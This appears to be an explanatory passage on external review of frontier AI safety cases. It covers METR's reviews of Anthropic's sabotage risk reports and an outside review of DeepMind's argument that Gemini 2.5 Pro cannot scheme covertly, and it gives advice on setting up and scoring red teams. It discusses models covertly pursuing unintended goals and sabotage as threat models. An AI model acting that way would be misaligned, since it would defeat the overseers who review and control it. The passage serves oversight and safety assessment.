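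Both reviews accepted the report's estimate of the risk but questioned some of its arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues say that writing the report and working with the reviewers led Anthropic to revise its account of how sabotage might happen. The process also supported training changes intended to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism, and think more time for discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements.

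The two endorsements are not fully independent, because METR also received a draft of the internal review. METR's reviewers could have missed some of the same flaws as the internal team, especially if they read the draft before forming their own view. The stakes were also low. Anthropic (2025) states that the report was not yet "load-bearing" under its policy, so the exercise could not show how the company would respond if reviewers called a model unsafe just before a launch.

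METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to METR (2026), Anthropic provided five passages missing from the public version, another draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR says on its page about the reviews that it assessed both the 11 February report and a revised version of 3 March, and it recommends its review of the earlier one. Reviewers who help improve a report can end up judging their own work, and publishing a review of the original lets readers see which faults the company had missed.

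Reviewers can also find risks that a report leaves out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that another Anthropic report's argument about catastrophic risk from AI that automates research and development overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Checking all the evidence in the report would not have revealed this gap. The review also notes that neither it nor the report covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Even a thorough review can leave the newest system unexamined.

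*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by a different group, which had much less access. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Their only contact with DeepMind was a clarification before they began and an invitation to comment on a draft near the end.

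DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers questioned both parts. Against the first, they cited accidents in which one faulty change got past ordinary controls even though nobody was trying to hide it. In 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

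The CrowdStrike case weakens DeepMind's claim, although a saboteur, unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, has to hide her intentions. The Knight Capital case is less convincing, because the loss was about half of Barrett and colleagues' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

On the second part, they judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on the particular tasks DeepMind set, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. This gap between test performance and ability in real use is common in safety arguments, and a red team can look for it without any secret information.

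Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developers' confirmation bias. This made them more likely to find real flaws, but also more likely to object to sound parts of the argument. They also judged the document by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. Some of the gaps they found may exist only because DeepMind wrote the document as a research paper.

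The reviewers with broad access accepted the developer's conclusion, while those with little access found important gaps. METR may have been reassured because its access let it resolve questions that a published document leaves open. But the two groups also examined different arguments in different ways, so nobody can tell from these cases how much access changes a verdict.

Outside experts can also assess the risk for themselves instead of reviewing a developer's report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessment like this is less likely to be limited by one company's argument, though METR still needed the companies to take part.

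### Setting up a red team

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outside assessments should work, how much they should cover, or how developers should disclose and act on the results. It adds that risk management standards give limited guidance on making assessors independent. The table lists ways the company with the coding agent could avoid some common failures.

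| Choice | How it can go wrong | A better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The manager allows attacks on the agent but no questions about her reasons for trusting it | The board asks whether the whole safety argument is sound, and the team can add questions |
| Independence | The manager under review sets the team's pay and budget | The board or an executive from another department sets them |
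| Access | The team sees only a summary | The team chooses which records to read and whom to interview |
| Timing | The team reports after the launch | The team begins with a draft of the argument and reports before the decision |
| Duty to reply | The manager thanks the team and files its report | She answers every serious finding in writing before the launch |
| Turnover | Long-serving members come to share the developers' assumptions | The company replaces some of the members each year |

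A red team that starts early can get a weak argument changed before the manager commits to it, but the team may then become attached to the version it helped write. Someone who joined late could do the final review. Replacing all the members at once would lose their knowledge of the system, so staggered terms of three or four years, as for auditors, seem sensible.

A red team, like a new auditor, should form its own view before it reads the developer's. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers first work out, individually and then as a group, how the system could cause harm. One round of their own review took about four person-months. A company that releases a new model every few months may consider this too slow, but it could have the team review the general argument once and then re-examine only the parts that each new model affects.

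The manager's duty to reply to the red team should work like the duty to answer a concern. She can fix the flaw, explain why she thinks the team is wrong, or accept the risk, but she has to say which. If she accepts a serious risk, someone senior to her should approve it, because otherwise she could reply to every finding without changing anything.

A review can follow every rule and still have no effect on the launch decision. One way to check for this is to ask the manager, before the review, what result would make her postpone the launch. If she cannot think of one, the review will probably not change her mind.

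### Judging the red team

A clean report is more reassuring when the team is better at finding flaws. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the argument for the coding agent's safety contains a serious flaw, and that the team never objects to a sound argument. The table shows the chance that a flaw remains after the team reports finding none (all figures in this example and the next two are invented).

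| Share of serious flaws the team finds | Chance of a serious flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |

If the weakest team reports no flaws, the estimated risk hardly changes. The company can estimate a team's detection rate by giving it short safety arguments with known flaws. One might rely on tests of an older version of the agent, and another might treat the absence of incidents as proof that reviewers would notice one. The set should also include sound arguments that look doubtful, and the team should have to name the flaw in each flawed argument.

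Suppose a red team finds the flaws in 8 of 10 faulty arguments and wrongly objects to 3 of 10 sound ones. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes faulty arguments from sound ones, is about 1.4, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.6. That interval is too wide to rank two similar teams, though a team that found only one of the ten flaws would clearly need replacing or retraining.

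Two teams that review the same real argument separately can also help estimate how many flaws both have missed. If one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it has also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 16, so about 4 remain. The true number is probably higher, because two teams, like two code readers, tend to miss the same flaws.

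Finding flaws is of little use if nobody acts on them, so the company should also record which decisions the team changes. Before each review, the manager writes down what she plans to do and how sure she is that the system is safe. Afterwards she records her final decision and any finding that changed her plan. A year without changes could mean that her decisions were already good, that the team is weak, or that she ignores it. The seeded cases can show whether the team is weak, and her written replies can help show whether she ignores it.

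A red team can change a decision without improving it. If it persuades the manager to delay the agent's access to payments, someone should later check whether the flaw it reported was real and whether the delay prevented any harm. The company should also check some of the findings she rejected, to learn whether the team is often wrong or is often right but rarely persuades her.
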